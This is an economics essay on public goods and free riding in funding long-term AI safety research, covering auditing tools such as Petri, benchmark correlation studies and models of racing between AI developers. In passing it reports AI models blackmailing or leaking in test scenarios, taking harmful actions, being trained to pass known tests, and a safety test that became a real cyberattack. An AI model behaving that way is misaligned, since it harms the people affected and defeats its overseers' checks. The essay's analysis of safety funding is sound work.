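# Public goods and free riding in the funding and coordination of long-term AI safety research

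## What public goods are and why people free-ride on them

A public good is something that people can use without leaving less for others, and that they can use even if they did not pay for it. National defence and clean air are the usual examples. Economists expect people to buy too little of such goods, because each person does better by free riding, which means enjoying the good while others pay for it. The theory is relevant to long-term AI safety research, which aims to keep future, more capable AI systems under control and harmless, because its results can help many people who did not pay for them.

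A recent example is Petri, a program that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025 to search language models for deception and other unwanted behaviour. A researcher describes in plain words what to look for, Petri runs conversations with the model being tested, and other language models score the transcripts and pick out the worst for a person to read. Anthropic tried it on 14 leading models. Anthropic paid to build the tool, but anyone can download and use it for free, including its rivals. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* mentions its use in a collaboration with OpenAI, a direct competitor, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) lists the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, among the adopters. In May 2026, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, the company passed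 the project to a nonprofit.

### Rivalry and excludability

Petri is non-rival because a second company can run it without leaving less for the first. Now that the code is public, it is also non-excludable, since Anthropic cannot stop a company that did not pay from using it. A good can have both properties, only one, or neither, which gives four kinds. The examples below come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues).

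| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: an oil reserve | Club good: a satellite network, an academic journal |
| **Non-excludable** | Common good: ocean fish stocks | Public good: a stable climate, the eradication of a disease |

Non-rivalry alone is enough to disrupt an ordinary market. The economist Paul Samuelson observed in 1954 that serving one more user of a non-rival good costs nothing, so the efficient price is zero, and at that price nobody has a business reason to supply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, which recounts the argument, adds that excludability depends on technology, not logic. Anyone with an aerial in range can receive a television broadcast, while a cable channel reaches only subscribers. Anthropic could have shared Petri with only a few paying companies, which would have made it a club good. AI safety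 research includes both excludable and non-excludable work, so not all of it belongs in the bottom right-hand box.

### Ten funders, alone and together

Samuelson also worked out how much of a public good a group should buy. With a private good, each buyer weighs the price against that buyer's own benefit. One unit of a public good serves everybody at once, so the benefits have to be added up. Leaving aside the harm that taxes themselves can do, efficient supply requires, as Bergstrom (1993) puts it in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, that the sum of what each person would give up for one more unit equal the cost of that unit. Write G for the total amount, b′(G) for what one more unit is worth to a person, and c for what the unit costs:

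- **Joint optimum:** b₁′(G) + b₂′(G) + … + bₙ′(G) = c
- **Each payer alone:** bᵢ′(G) = c

The second line has one person's benefit where the first has everyone's, and the whole problem of undersupply comes from that difference.

Suppose ten funders each gain 2√G million dollars from a body of research, where G is their total spending in millions of dollars. The square root gives diminishing returns. The first million dollars spent is worth $2 million to each funder, and the hundredth is worth about $0.1 million. When total spending is G, one more dollar from any funder brings each of them about 1/√G dollars.

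A funder acting alone keeps paying until 1/√G falls to 1, at G = 1. Once the total reaches 1 million, whoever paid it, no funder gains by adding to it. If the ten funders decide together, they add up their benefits and keep paying until 10/√G falls to 1, at G = 100. With the cost split equally, the results are as follows:

| Millions of dollars | Acting alone | Acting jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending, G | 1 | 100 |
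| Each funder pays | 0.1 | 10 |
| Each funder's benefit, 2√G | 2 | 20 |
| Each funder's net gain | 1.9 | 10 |

Everyone is more than five times better off under the joint plan, but the plan fails unless something binds the funders to it. If nine of them pay their 10 million and the tenth backs out, total spending drops from 100 million to 90 million, and the tenth funder's benefit falls from 20 million to about 18.97 million. The tenth funder loses about 1 million in benefit but saves 10 million, and each of the other nine has the same incentive to back out. The economist Mancur Olson turned this reasoning into a general theory of groups. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that the result holds even when all the members want the same thing and agree on how to get it.

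More funders widen the gap. With twenty of them, the voluntary total is still 1, while the joint optimum rises to 400. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian proves the general result for identical contributors, that the voluntary amount stays the same as their number grows while the optimal amount rises. Olson was more pessimistic and thought that very large groups would normally supply nothing. He conceded in a footnote that if a good was cheap enough for one member to buy, someone would still buy it however many people joined. But he thought such cases hardly ever arise, since most things a large group wants cost more than any one member stands to gain.

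### When one large beneficiary pays

According to Olson, a member will provide the good alone if their own gain exceeds its entire cost. He called a group with at least one such member "privileged". The ten funders are already a privileged group, because any one of them could spend the whole 1 million and gain 2 million.

The supply rises if one funder gains more from the good than the others do. If that funder gains 6√G, three times as much as each of the others, it keeps paying until 3/√G = 1, so G rises from 1 to 9. The other nine now receive 6 million each without spending anything, and they have no reason to add more. The large funder pays the whole cost and gets a quarter of the benefit. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones. The supply is still far below the joint optimum, which has risen to 144.

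Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied the idea to NATO. In 1964 the United States, by far the largest member, spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, against 5.5% for Germany and 1.7% for Luxembourg. The fit is loose, though, since Portugal, one of the smallest members, spent 7.7%, the second-highest share. The model also predicts less free riding once it allows for wealth, because a country that has already sacrificed a lot wants to stop spending sooner, which leaves smaller countries some reason to contribute.

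The order in which people decide also matters. Suppose the large funder gains only a little more than the others, 2.4√G. If everyone decides at once, this funder pays for everything and G is 1.44. If it can credibly commit first to paying nothing, the other nine will contribute 1 million in total, and the large funder's net gain rises from 1.44 to 2.4. Varian shows that when contributions add up in this way, deciding in turn never produces more of the good than deciding simultaneously, and sometimes produces less.

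Olson thought that when no member of a group gains enough to provide a public good alone, the outcome depends on whether members notice if others contribute. A small group whose members can see who has contributed may or may not reach an agreement. In a large group where no single contribution makes a visible difference, people contribute only if they face what Olson called a selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on each individual's choice.

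### Sums, best shots and weakest links

So far, each dollar contributed has added to the total. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods do not work this way. Varian illustrates three cases with a city's defences. If safety depends on the total labour put into one wall, efforts add up. If attackers will come over the lowest stretch of the wall, safety depends on the smallest effort, and the wall is a weakest-link good. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, safety depends on the largest effort, and the defence is a best-shot good.

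Under the weakest-link rule, each of the ten funders gains 2√m, where m is the smallest contribution anyone makes. Each is willing to match the others up to m = 1, which is also the joint optimum, because all ten must pay to raise the minimum and all ten benefit. Self-interested funders will therefore reach the optimum if they trust one another. If one of them will give only 0.2, the rest have no reason to give more, and Varian notes that any common level between zero and the maximum can be stable. When funders differ, the one with the least to gain relative to cost sets the level for all.

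Under the best-shot rule, ten gifts of 0.1 are worth no more than a single gift of 0.1. Somebody has to put up the full million, netting 1 million, while the nine who hang back net 2 million each. Everyone would like to be among the nine. Hirshleifer concluded that undersupply is milder than usual for weakest-link goods and worse than usual for best-shot goods. (In Varian's simpler model the best-shot case comes out the same as the adding-up case, since a single party ends up paying in both.)

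Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the ranking with people who chose in sequence, and the results strongly supported it. They start from the observation that people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts, so the drop from 100 to 1 in the example is better read as the direction of the incentives than as a forecast.

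### Crowding out

Government funding can lead private funders to give less, an effect economists call crowding out. Suppose the government taxes each of the ten funders 0.05 million and spends the resulting 0.5 million on the research. Each funder was giving 0.1 million, counts the tax as half of that gift, and cuts its voluntary giving to 0.05 million. Private giving falls by 0.5 million, so total funding stays at 1 million.

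Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian showed in 1986 that the effect does not depend on particular numbers or a special form of preferences. They proved that redistributing income among contributors to a public good leaves its total supply unchanged, as long as the same people go on contributing, because those who gain income increase their contributions by exactly as much as the others reduce theirs. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, explain that a lump-sum tax on contributors that pays for the same good works the same way, so public money displaces private money dollar for dollar. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, count this among the surprises that occupied economists for two decades.

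The theorem holds only if the tax falls on people who already give and takes from each no more than they were giving. In its setting, which has one private good, a transfer from someone who gives nothing to someone who gives raises total spending on the public good. A large enough programme also raises the total, because private gifts cannot fall below zero. If the government takes 10 million from each funder, private gifts drop to zero and total spending is 100 million.

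Donors' motives also affect crowding out. To explain how people actually give to charity, the economist James Andreoni proposed that donors get a "warm glow" from the act of giving as well as a benefit from the result. Such donors do not regard a tax payment as a perfect substitute for a gift, so tax-funded provision only partly crowds out private giving. This seems more realistic than the pure theorem, whose implications the economists Robin Boadway and Michael Keen described as "apparently implausible".

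The mechanism does not require a government. If an eleventh funder contributes 0.6 million, the original ten need to contribute only 0.4 million between them.

### Externalities, long-term research and the possible payers

Public goods and externalities are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. If a chatbot helps a swindler empty a pensioner's bank account, the company that released it has imposed an external cost, but the loss is not public because it falls on the pensioner alone. The two ideas overlap when someone voluntarily pays for a public good. At G = 100, a funder who spends one more dollar gets back about 10 cents, and the other nine together get about 90 cents, which is an external benefit. The difference affects the remedy. Making a developer (a company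 that trains advanced AI models) liable for the damage its model does gives it a reason to make that model safe, but no reason to consider what its research would be worth to everyone else.

Blomquist and colleagues separate problems that AI systems already cause, such as algorithmic bias and loss of privacy, from longer-term questions about keeping human control and preventing catastrophe. Safety research is long-term if its main benefit comes in the future. For example, testing today's chatbots for deception is long-term research if it mainly helps prepare for stronger systems, but building a filter to stop a current chatbot from leaking customer records is not.

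Developers, donors and governments could all fund the long-term work. Developers are few and compete with one another for customers. Donors, both individuals and foundations, can pay for research that brings them no revenue. Governments can use taxes to solve free riding among their own citizens, but not between countries. Blomquist and colleagues suggest, however, that the most powerful states may form a privileged group in Olson's sense, with enough at stake to pay regardless of what others do. Some beneficiaries cannot pay because they are not yet born. Their benefits count as much as anyone's in Samuelson's sum, so funders who cooperated perfectly but counted only their own benefits would still fund too little.

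## Which parts of AI safety are public goods

"AI safety" can mean a field of research, the tools and methods it produces, a property of a particular model, or a world in which no AI system has caused a disaster. Free riding is a serious problem for some of these but hardly affects others. The table applies the tests of rivalry and excludability to six parts of AI safety.

| | Does one use leave less for others? | Can the owner shut people out? | Kind of good |
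|---|---|---|---|
| A published finding | No | No | Public good |
| An evaluation tool | No | Only if the owner withholds it | Public if released, club good if not |
| An unpublished safeguard | No | Yes | Club good |
| A safely trained model | Running it does, its harmlessness does not | Customers yes, bystanders no | Mixed |
| Researchers and computing power | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| The absence of a catastrophe | No | No | Public good |

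A finding becomes a public good only once someone publishes it. Suppose a researcher discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes. Any number of companies could use that knowledge, but the researcher's employer can keep it secret. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that private investors put less into inventions than is best for society, because others can copy an idea. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) applies his point to developers that protect their models with confidentiality agreements. Blomquist and colleagues expect secrecy to fade in this field, where open papers and open code have long been normal. Until it does, rivals will lack the findings that developers withhold.

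Unlike most findings, evaluation tools such as Petri can become less informative with heavy use, even though copying them costs nothing. Developers can train a model to pass a known test, which then reveals less about how the model behaves elsewhere.

A safely trained model is partly a private good and partly a public good. The company can charge for access, and chips serving one customer cannot serve another at the same moment. But if the model refuses to help someone make a pathogen, the people who would have caught the disease benefit whether or not they are customers.

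Researchers and computing power are ordinary private inputs, so the public-good argument applies to what they produce rather than to the inputs themselves. A researcher who spends the year at one company is not available to another, and a sudden rise in funding may push up salaries more than it increases the amount of research.

The clearest public good in the table is the absence of a catastrophe, because nobody can limit it to those who paid for it. A company that spent nothing on safety would survive along with everyone else, and so would its customers and their descendants. A safeguard is easier to withhold, since the company that develops it can keep it secret.

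### From friendly AI to three layers

*Friendly AI as a global public good* (AI Impacts, 2016), an essay from a research project on the future of AI, was an early attempt to work out which parts of AI safety are public goods. It used "friendly AI" to mean AI far beyond human ability that is safe and that its owners use for the benefit of humanity. It borrowed the economist Scott Barrett's classification, which sorts global public goods by what their supply depends on: the single best effort, the weakest effort, the total effort, everyone refraining from something, or everyone adopting the same standard.

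The essay assumed that governments would lead the development of such AI and split the problem in two. The technical part was to give the system the right values and keep it under control. On its own, this was a single-best-effort good, like defending the Earth against an asteroid, because one country could do the work for everybody and might well find it worthwhile. The political part was to stop whichever country got there first from keeping the benefits for itself. According to the essay, this was much harder to achieve and required mutual restraint, like the non-use of nuclear weapons. The essay argued that governments would make a substantial attempt at the technical problem if they were not racing one another, but that they probably would be racing.

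This conclusion is more hopeful than Hirshleifer's result that undersupply is worst for best-shot goods. Both can be true, because a country that pays only for its own protection can provide a lot of the good and still provide less than would be best for the world. The essay's conclusion also depends on the payer having as much at stake as a whole country. Companies lead AI development today, and a company's own losses in a catastrophe would be only a small fraction of the world's.

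By 2024 several international groups were calling AI safety, or something near it, a global public good, but they applied the term to different things. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice applied it to technical safety measures and ways to verify them. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed, applied it to shared scientific understanding. A Chinese report released in Shanghai applied it to the capacity to govern AI.

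Blomquist and colleagues responded in March 2025 by sorting the candidate public goods into layers. The technical layer contains safe and reliable systems, open testing tools and safety protocols. Unlike clean air, these are man-made and need maintenance. The knowledge layer is scientific understanding of what AI can do and how it fails. It grows more valuable as more people contribute, but the expertise to use it is concentrated in a few institutions. The institutional layer covers governance arrangements, such as procedures for responding to incidents, that organisations can copy from one another. The specialists who make those procedures work are scarce, so that part of the layer is rival.

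The layers are a useful inventory, but they do not show who will pay, because each contains some things that owners can withhold and some that they cannot. The paper's distinction between the core good, which is that AI does no serious harm, and the tools for achieving it is more helpful for that purpose. The core good can be fully public even if a company owns every tool.

### One discovery, many developers

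A safety discovery is close to a best-shot good. If one team finds a reliable way to tell whether a model is lying, nobody needs a worse one. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification.

Applying a discovery is closer to a weakest-link good, because every developer has to use the safeguard, and one careless developer with a sufficiently dangerous model can undo the work of the rest. Varian shows that when costs differ, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more parties join, because a larger group is more likely to include a party with a very high cost. Even if each developer independently has a 99% chance of applying a safeguard properly, the chance that all of them do is about 90% with ten developers and 74% with thirty.

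Free research helps because it lowers the cost of taking precautions. But even when the paper describing a safeguard is free to read, using the safeguard may still require computing power, delay a release or turn away paying customers.

Two models from autumn 2026 examine how competing firms behave when they benefit from safety progress without contributing to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), safety research advances at a steady rate whatever the firms do, and the risk of disaster arises when capability gets too far ahead of it. Racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by slowing down alone, even if safety research advances almost as fast as the maximum rate of capability progress. The paper also describes a pacing strategy, in which the leading firm goes a chosen distance ahead of safety research and then pauses until the research or its rival catches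 up. Faster safety research does not by itself move firms from racing to pacing.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how much of the benefit of safety research would be lost because companies race faster in response. In its model, when safety effort becomes more effective, racing companies move more of their computing power into research on stronger systems, in one case raising its share from 50% to 61%. The faster race cancels 26–34% of the safety gain. Roughly two-thirds or more of the gain remains, which is a good reason to do the research but doesn't show that research alone is enough.

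*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that much AI safety research measures how dangerous a model is, and that a bad result helps only if the developer is in a position to hold the model back. Faster development also leaves less time for research. If development runs twice as fast, each generation of AI is available to help with safety work for half as long before a stronger one replaces it.

### Safety methods that also sell

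Companies have ordinary business reasons to fund some safety methods. The standard example is training on human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the first to give answers that the second predicts people would prefer. This can teach a model to refuse a request for help building a bomb. It also teaches the model to answer the question the user asked. Customers will pay for that, so a company indifferent to safety would still use the method. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) accordingly treated alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, as important both commercially and for safety.

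The same usefulness gives companies a reason for secrecy. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay, suggests that companies may not want rivals to have safety methods that improve a product, such as ways to stop a model from gaming its training targets. A commenter on the essay made the same point about scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. The commenter thought that scalable oversight makes up much of the safety research inside companies and helps capabilities enough that they would probably rather not publish it. These are informed guesses, but they follow from the companies' incentives. Safety methods that help sell a product will probably be funded but not shared enough.

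Some safety measures need advanced AI to work, and sharing others can spread abilities that governments or companies would rather contain. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". Their example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which can help people supervise AI but also help them build riskier applications.

### The Safetywashing study

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured one form of this entanglement by testing whether more capable models also score better on safety tests. If they do, a company can train a bigger model and advertise the result as safety progress, hence the title.

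The researchers studied 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They combined each model's results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into a capability score, using principal component analysis to find the weighted average that best separates the models. For chat models, this score captured about 71% of the variation in results. They adjusted every safety score so that higher meant safer, then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and computed how closely the rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1.

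| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in scalable oversight research | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 0.62 |
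| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike across age, gender and race | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and the researchers called anything below 0.40 low. Around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. Two of them, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, measure what training on human feedback is meant to improve. Some of the best base models still beat many chat models on MT-Bench, so a stronger model could make up for its lack of assistant training on that measure.

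Small choices in measurement could give an entirely different answer about which parts of AI safety are public goods. For example, a model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated at about 0.96 with accuracy across chat models, because accuracy is part of its formula. A measure of calibration error alone correlated with accuracy at 0.20.

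Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that bigger models will not solve. This is sensible advice for funders, since a property that improves with every commercial upgrade does not need donations. But the correlations are weaker evidence of entanglement than they may seem, because they compare different models and cannot show that a given safety method makes a model more useful. They also cannot show that a safety problem is going away, since a benchmark may not measure the problem.

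A reader raised a related objection in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's online summary. Newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training, so a high correlation may reflect what developers happened to do. If developers began removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the −0.88 correlation would turn positive. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations reveal no intrinsic link and might not hold for later models, but defended them as a starting point. The researcher expected training on human feedback to tie truthfulness and politeness to capability, but the team had found smaller and less consistent differences between base and chat models than it expected.

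Despite having just warned against entangled benchmarks, the researcher also hoped for training methods that entangle every safety property with capability. This makes economic sense because if the profitable way to build a model is also the safe way, companies will supply safety while pursuing their own interests, and the free-rider problem shrinks.

### Later tests of how models act

Most of the high correlations in 2024 came from tests of what models know or how well they answer. Later studies looked more at what models do and found a weaker connection.

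Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024–25 and scored their capability with two knowledge exams. Capability correlated at 0.60 with completing customer-service tasks, 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks, and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, so the more knowledgeable models behaved somewhat worse in those scenarios. The negative correlation weakened to −0.16 when the team extended the test to 40 models, and both estimates are too uncertain to deserve much weight. Perhaps more tellingly, models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety from one developer to another. The study cannot establish why, but this difference fits the idea that safety depends partly on what developers choose to do.

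Other studies point the same way:

- *PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak link between general capability and how readily models take harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the most prone to harm, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked high on capability and was much less prone.
- *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) examined 18 open models that plan tasks for robots. Their success at making workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, but their scores for safety awareness only from 37.6% to 56.9%. Larger models looked safer mainly because more of their plans worked.
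- In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about human rights in people's lives, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 added 0.71 points for capability and took 0.09 points off the safety score.

These results are mixed partly because safety benchmarks measure different things. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared 134 models on eight benchmarks. A single underlying ability explained 47% of the variation in scores, while three explained 77%. Strictness in refusing requests was almost unrelated to the ability behind TruthfulQA. A donor who pays for safety as measured by one benchmark may therefore get very little of the safety that other benchmarks measure.

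### Where the argument fits

The public-good argument is strongest for published research that brings its funder little revenue, such as exploratory work on controlling systems more capable than today's. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that such work is probably undersupplied because its costs are fixed and upfront, while much of the benefit goes to others. Blomquist and colleagues list several other kinds of work that are separable from capability, including testing protocols, tools for detecting harmful content, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms. Removing weapons knowledge from models also fits the argument fairly well. The problem grows as models improve, and most of the people the work protects will never be customers.

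Scalable oversight and interpretability are harder to classify as public goods. Blomquist and colleagues describe scalable oversight as entangled with capability, which is consistent with the 0.89 for QuALITY. They are less consistent about interpretability, using it as their example of the paradox but also listing it among the tools that people could credibly separate from capability. Companies will pay for much of this work anyway, so an outside funder can add most by supporting the parts with no near-term product or by requiring grantees to publish.

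The public goods argument applies poorly when safety work mainly improves a product, such as work on reliability or much of the training on human feedback. A donor who funds that work may only be saving a company money. The argument is also of little use in dealing with a careless developer who ignores a free safeguard. Funding another discovery does little to change that developer's incentives. Changing them requires rules, liability or pressure from customers.

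## What AI companies gain and lose by paying for safety research

Customers, courts and regulators give a developer some reason to pay for safety even if it cares only about profit. According to Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, customers pay more for a product they trust, and a company whose product hurts people loses business. Victims can sue it, and politicians may respond to an accident with rules that burden the whole industry. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They treat the company that cares only about profit as a worst case, not as a description of real companies, because staff and investors who also care about the public will nearly always push for more safety.

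Such incentives seem to work fairly well in some industries. Drug companies gain a lot by reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make these companies bear much of the cost of an unsafe product. These pressures are weaker in AI. A hospital that buys a language model cannot inspect it for hidden faults, and the developer may not be able to either. Waiting to see which models cause accidents is a poor way for customers to learn about the risks when the accidents can't be reversed.

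### Where private incentives fall short

Even a well-informed customer has little reason to pay for the protection of strangers. More than 8,000 Volkswagens were recalled in 2018 over a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. In AI, the buyer and the person at risk are often different people. When a court buys software that predicts who will reoffend, for example, the accused suffer from any bias in it. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, have so many causes that no victim could trace them to one company. Harms may also fall on people not yet born, who cannot boycott or sue the company responsible.

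A company also cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $1 billion, a 1% chance of losing its entire value. It therefore has a financial reason to spend up to $1 billion on removing the risk, although removing it would be worth $100 billion to society. Insurance and liability rules can narrow this gap, but as Askell and colleagues note, some losses would be too large for any insurer. Long-term safety research aims to prevent losses of that size.

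Companies also have less reason to pay for safety research that rivals can copy, as Arrow's point about inventions implies. If a safety technique costs $30 million to develop and would save each of five developers $10 million in accidents and lawsuits, none of them will pay for it alone. One might do so if it could keep the technique secret and use it to win customers, but then the other four would go without it.

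However, a company also benefits when its rivals become safer, because one developer's accident can lead to regulation of them all. This may be part of why Anthropic gives Petri away.

### A race to build the first powerful AI

Competition can weaken these incentives further. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first AI, on the assumption that the first one will be extremely powerful. The race works as follows:

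1. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e is 1. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If μ is large, the most capable team will usually win, so nobody gains much by skimping on safety.

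Suppose two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 both start with a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.8 to this team, since that is the chance that its AI will work, and losing is worth nothing, so the extra percentage point is worth 0.008. The cut also adds a percentage point to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team makes the cut, and its rival reasons the same way. They stop at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and loss from another cut of 0.01 are both 0.005, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

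Neither team has improved its chance of winning, because both have cut their precautions equally. With complete safety each could have expected a payoff of 0.5, and now each expects 0.25. Like the ten funders, both teams would have been better off under a joint plan.

When teams know nothing about capabilities, the general solution for the safety level is s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where μ is the importance of capability, e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. Safety falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises when capability matters more. In the example, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the safety level to 0.2.

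Armstrong and colleagues then asked what happens when the teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so the weakest teams gamble the most. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. A leader that is only just ahead can afford very little caution. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

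| Teams | Enmity, e | Importance of capability, μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is always the safest condition. Teams knowing everyone's capability is safer than teams knowing only their own in the two rows with low enmity, but more dangerous in the last row, where enmity is high and capability matters more.

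Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they reduce it if teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. At e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the chance of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to about 0.5% with five.

The percentages depend heavily on the assumption that the first team takes the whole prize. Askell and colleagues point out that coming first may not be much of an advantage in AI, since later companies can learn from the leader's research and from the market's reaction. They add that developers may be competing endlessly to stay ahead. An enmity of 1 also seems extreme for companies, because most managers would presumably much rather see a competitor succeed safely than see a disaster.

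The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, which isn't true of safety methods that improve the product. In another respect it is too optimistic, because it counts the harm a disaster would do to the teams but not to anyone else. Nobody knows the real values of e and μ, so the model is best read as showing which conditions make a race more dangerous.

### Safety along the supply chain

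The incentives look better for everyday errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides a language model and several client firms build competing products on it. The clients might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each client separately over the fee. Each client decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes before the clients compete for customers. Accidents cost the clients money, and more safety data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

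In this market, the clients generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer expensive mistakes has lower costs, so it can take customers from other agencies. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole, because other agencies lose them.

Under Tsoy's formulas, a client that lowers its costs gains (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much as the industry does, where m is the number of clients and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With four clients and γ = 0.5, the ratio is 2, so half of the client's gain comes out of its rivals' profits. In this example, if accident costs are inversely proportional to the amount of safety data, each client will aim for about 41% more data than would maximise the industry's profit.

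In the same example, the clients still aim for slightly less safety than would maximise the sum of profits and consumers' benefits. That measure of benefits leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, so the best level for society could be higher again.

The provider has the opposite problem. Its safety training improves every client's product, but it earns money from the improvement only through fees, and each client bargains to keep part of the gain. Suppose the provider has half the bargaining power and charges a subscription, so it receives half of the benefit it creates. Suppose also that its safety data is less useful to clients than their own, so that 100 of its examples are as useful as 10 of theirs, and 10,000 are as useful as 100. As long as the clients still do some training themselves, the provider will collect only about a quarter of the data that would be best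 for the industry. The clients would jointly be willing to pay it to do more, but they can't arrange this because each bargains over its fees separately.

A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic corresponds to the provider, so it may underinvest even in this fairly favourable market. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and models frequent, modest errors whose costs fall on the firms selling the product. The model by Armstrong and colleagues is much cruder, but it is closer to the case of a disaster whose victims are mostly outsiders.

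### Does outside research let developers do less?

In Tsoy's model, when the provider does more safety training, clients respond by doing less of their own. As long as they still do some, their reduction exactly offsets the provider's increase, and the product is no safer than before. Donors who fund safety research have reason to worry that others will similarly contribute less in response.

Charitable funding for safety can crowd out a developer's own safety spending, and some of the money saved may speed up the race to build more capable models. This can happen when a developer spends on safety only until the next dollar would bring in more revenue if spent on capabilities. Suppose such a developer plans to spend $50 million on safety training this year, and a charity then pays for a free tool that does $20 million worth of the same work. The developer can cut its safety training budget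 to $30 million and spend the difference on making its models more capable. If the tool is public, competitors can do the same.

But a donor displaces nothing by paying for research that no developer has a commercial reason to do.

Outside research might also reduce caution. When AI systems visibly misbehave, companies and governments become more worried and take more precautions. If research prevents the smaller accidents, they will worry less and may take fewer precautions.

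Events in the summer of 2026 give this idea some support. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes how a safety test of OpenAI's models in July turned into a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed three intrusions during its own tests that month. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and tightened its monitoring. The incidents were directly connected to the decision, though OpenAI had other reasons too, including signs that a forthcoming model might reach a critical level of hacking ability.

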